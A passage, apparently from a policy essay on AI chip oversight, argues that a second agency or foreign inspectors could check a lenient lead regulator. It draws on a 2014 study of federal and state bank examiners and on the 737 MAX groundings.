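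The best evidence for a second agency comes from banking. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule, which let Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compare how the two treated the same bank. In their 2014 study, federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. The study can't show which were right, but it suggests that a bank with only the more lenient examiner would have been held to a looser standard. In a chip programme, Energy's engineers could reinspect a random sample of Commerce's sites while Commerce inspected Energy's. Each agency would need the power to freeze what it found. Otherwise it could only complain in public, as Treasury did over Megaspeed.

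Foreign inspectors could be the strongest check on a lead agency that was lenient with its own country's companies. After the second 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, China's aviation regulator grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA grounded it two days after China did, when Europe had already acted too. Chinese inspectors would have a strong reason to look for American chips missing from the register, but none to object if the agency treated small American owners harshly or steered their servers to a favoured cloud company. They might also stay quiet about an American military cluster if the United States was overlooking one of China's.
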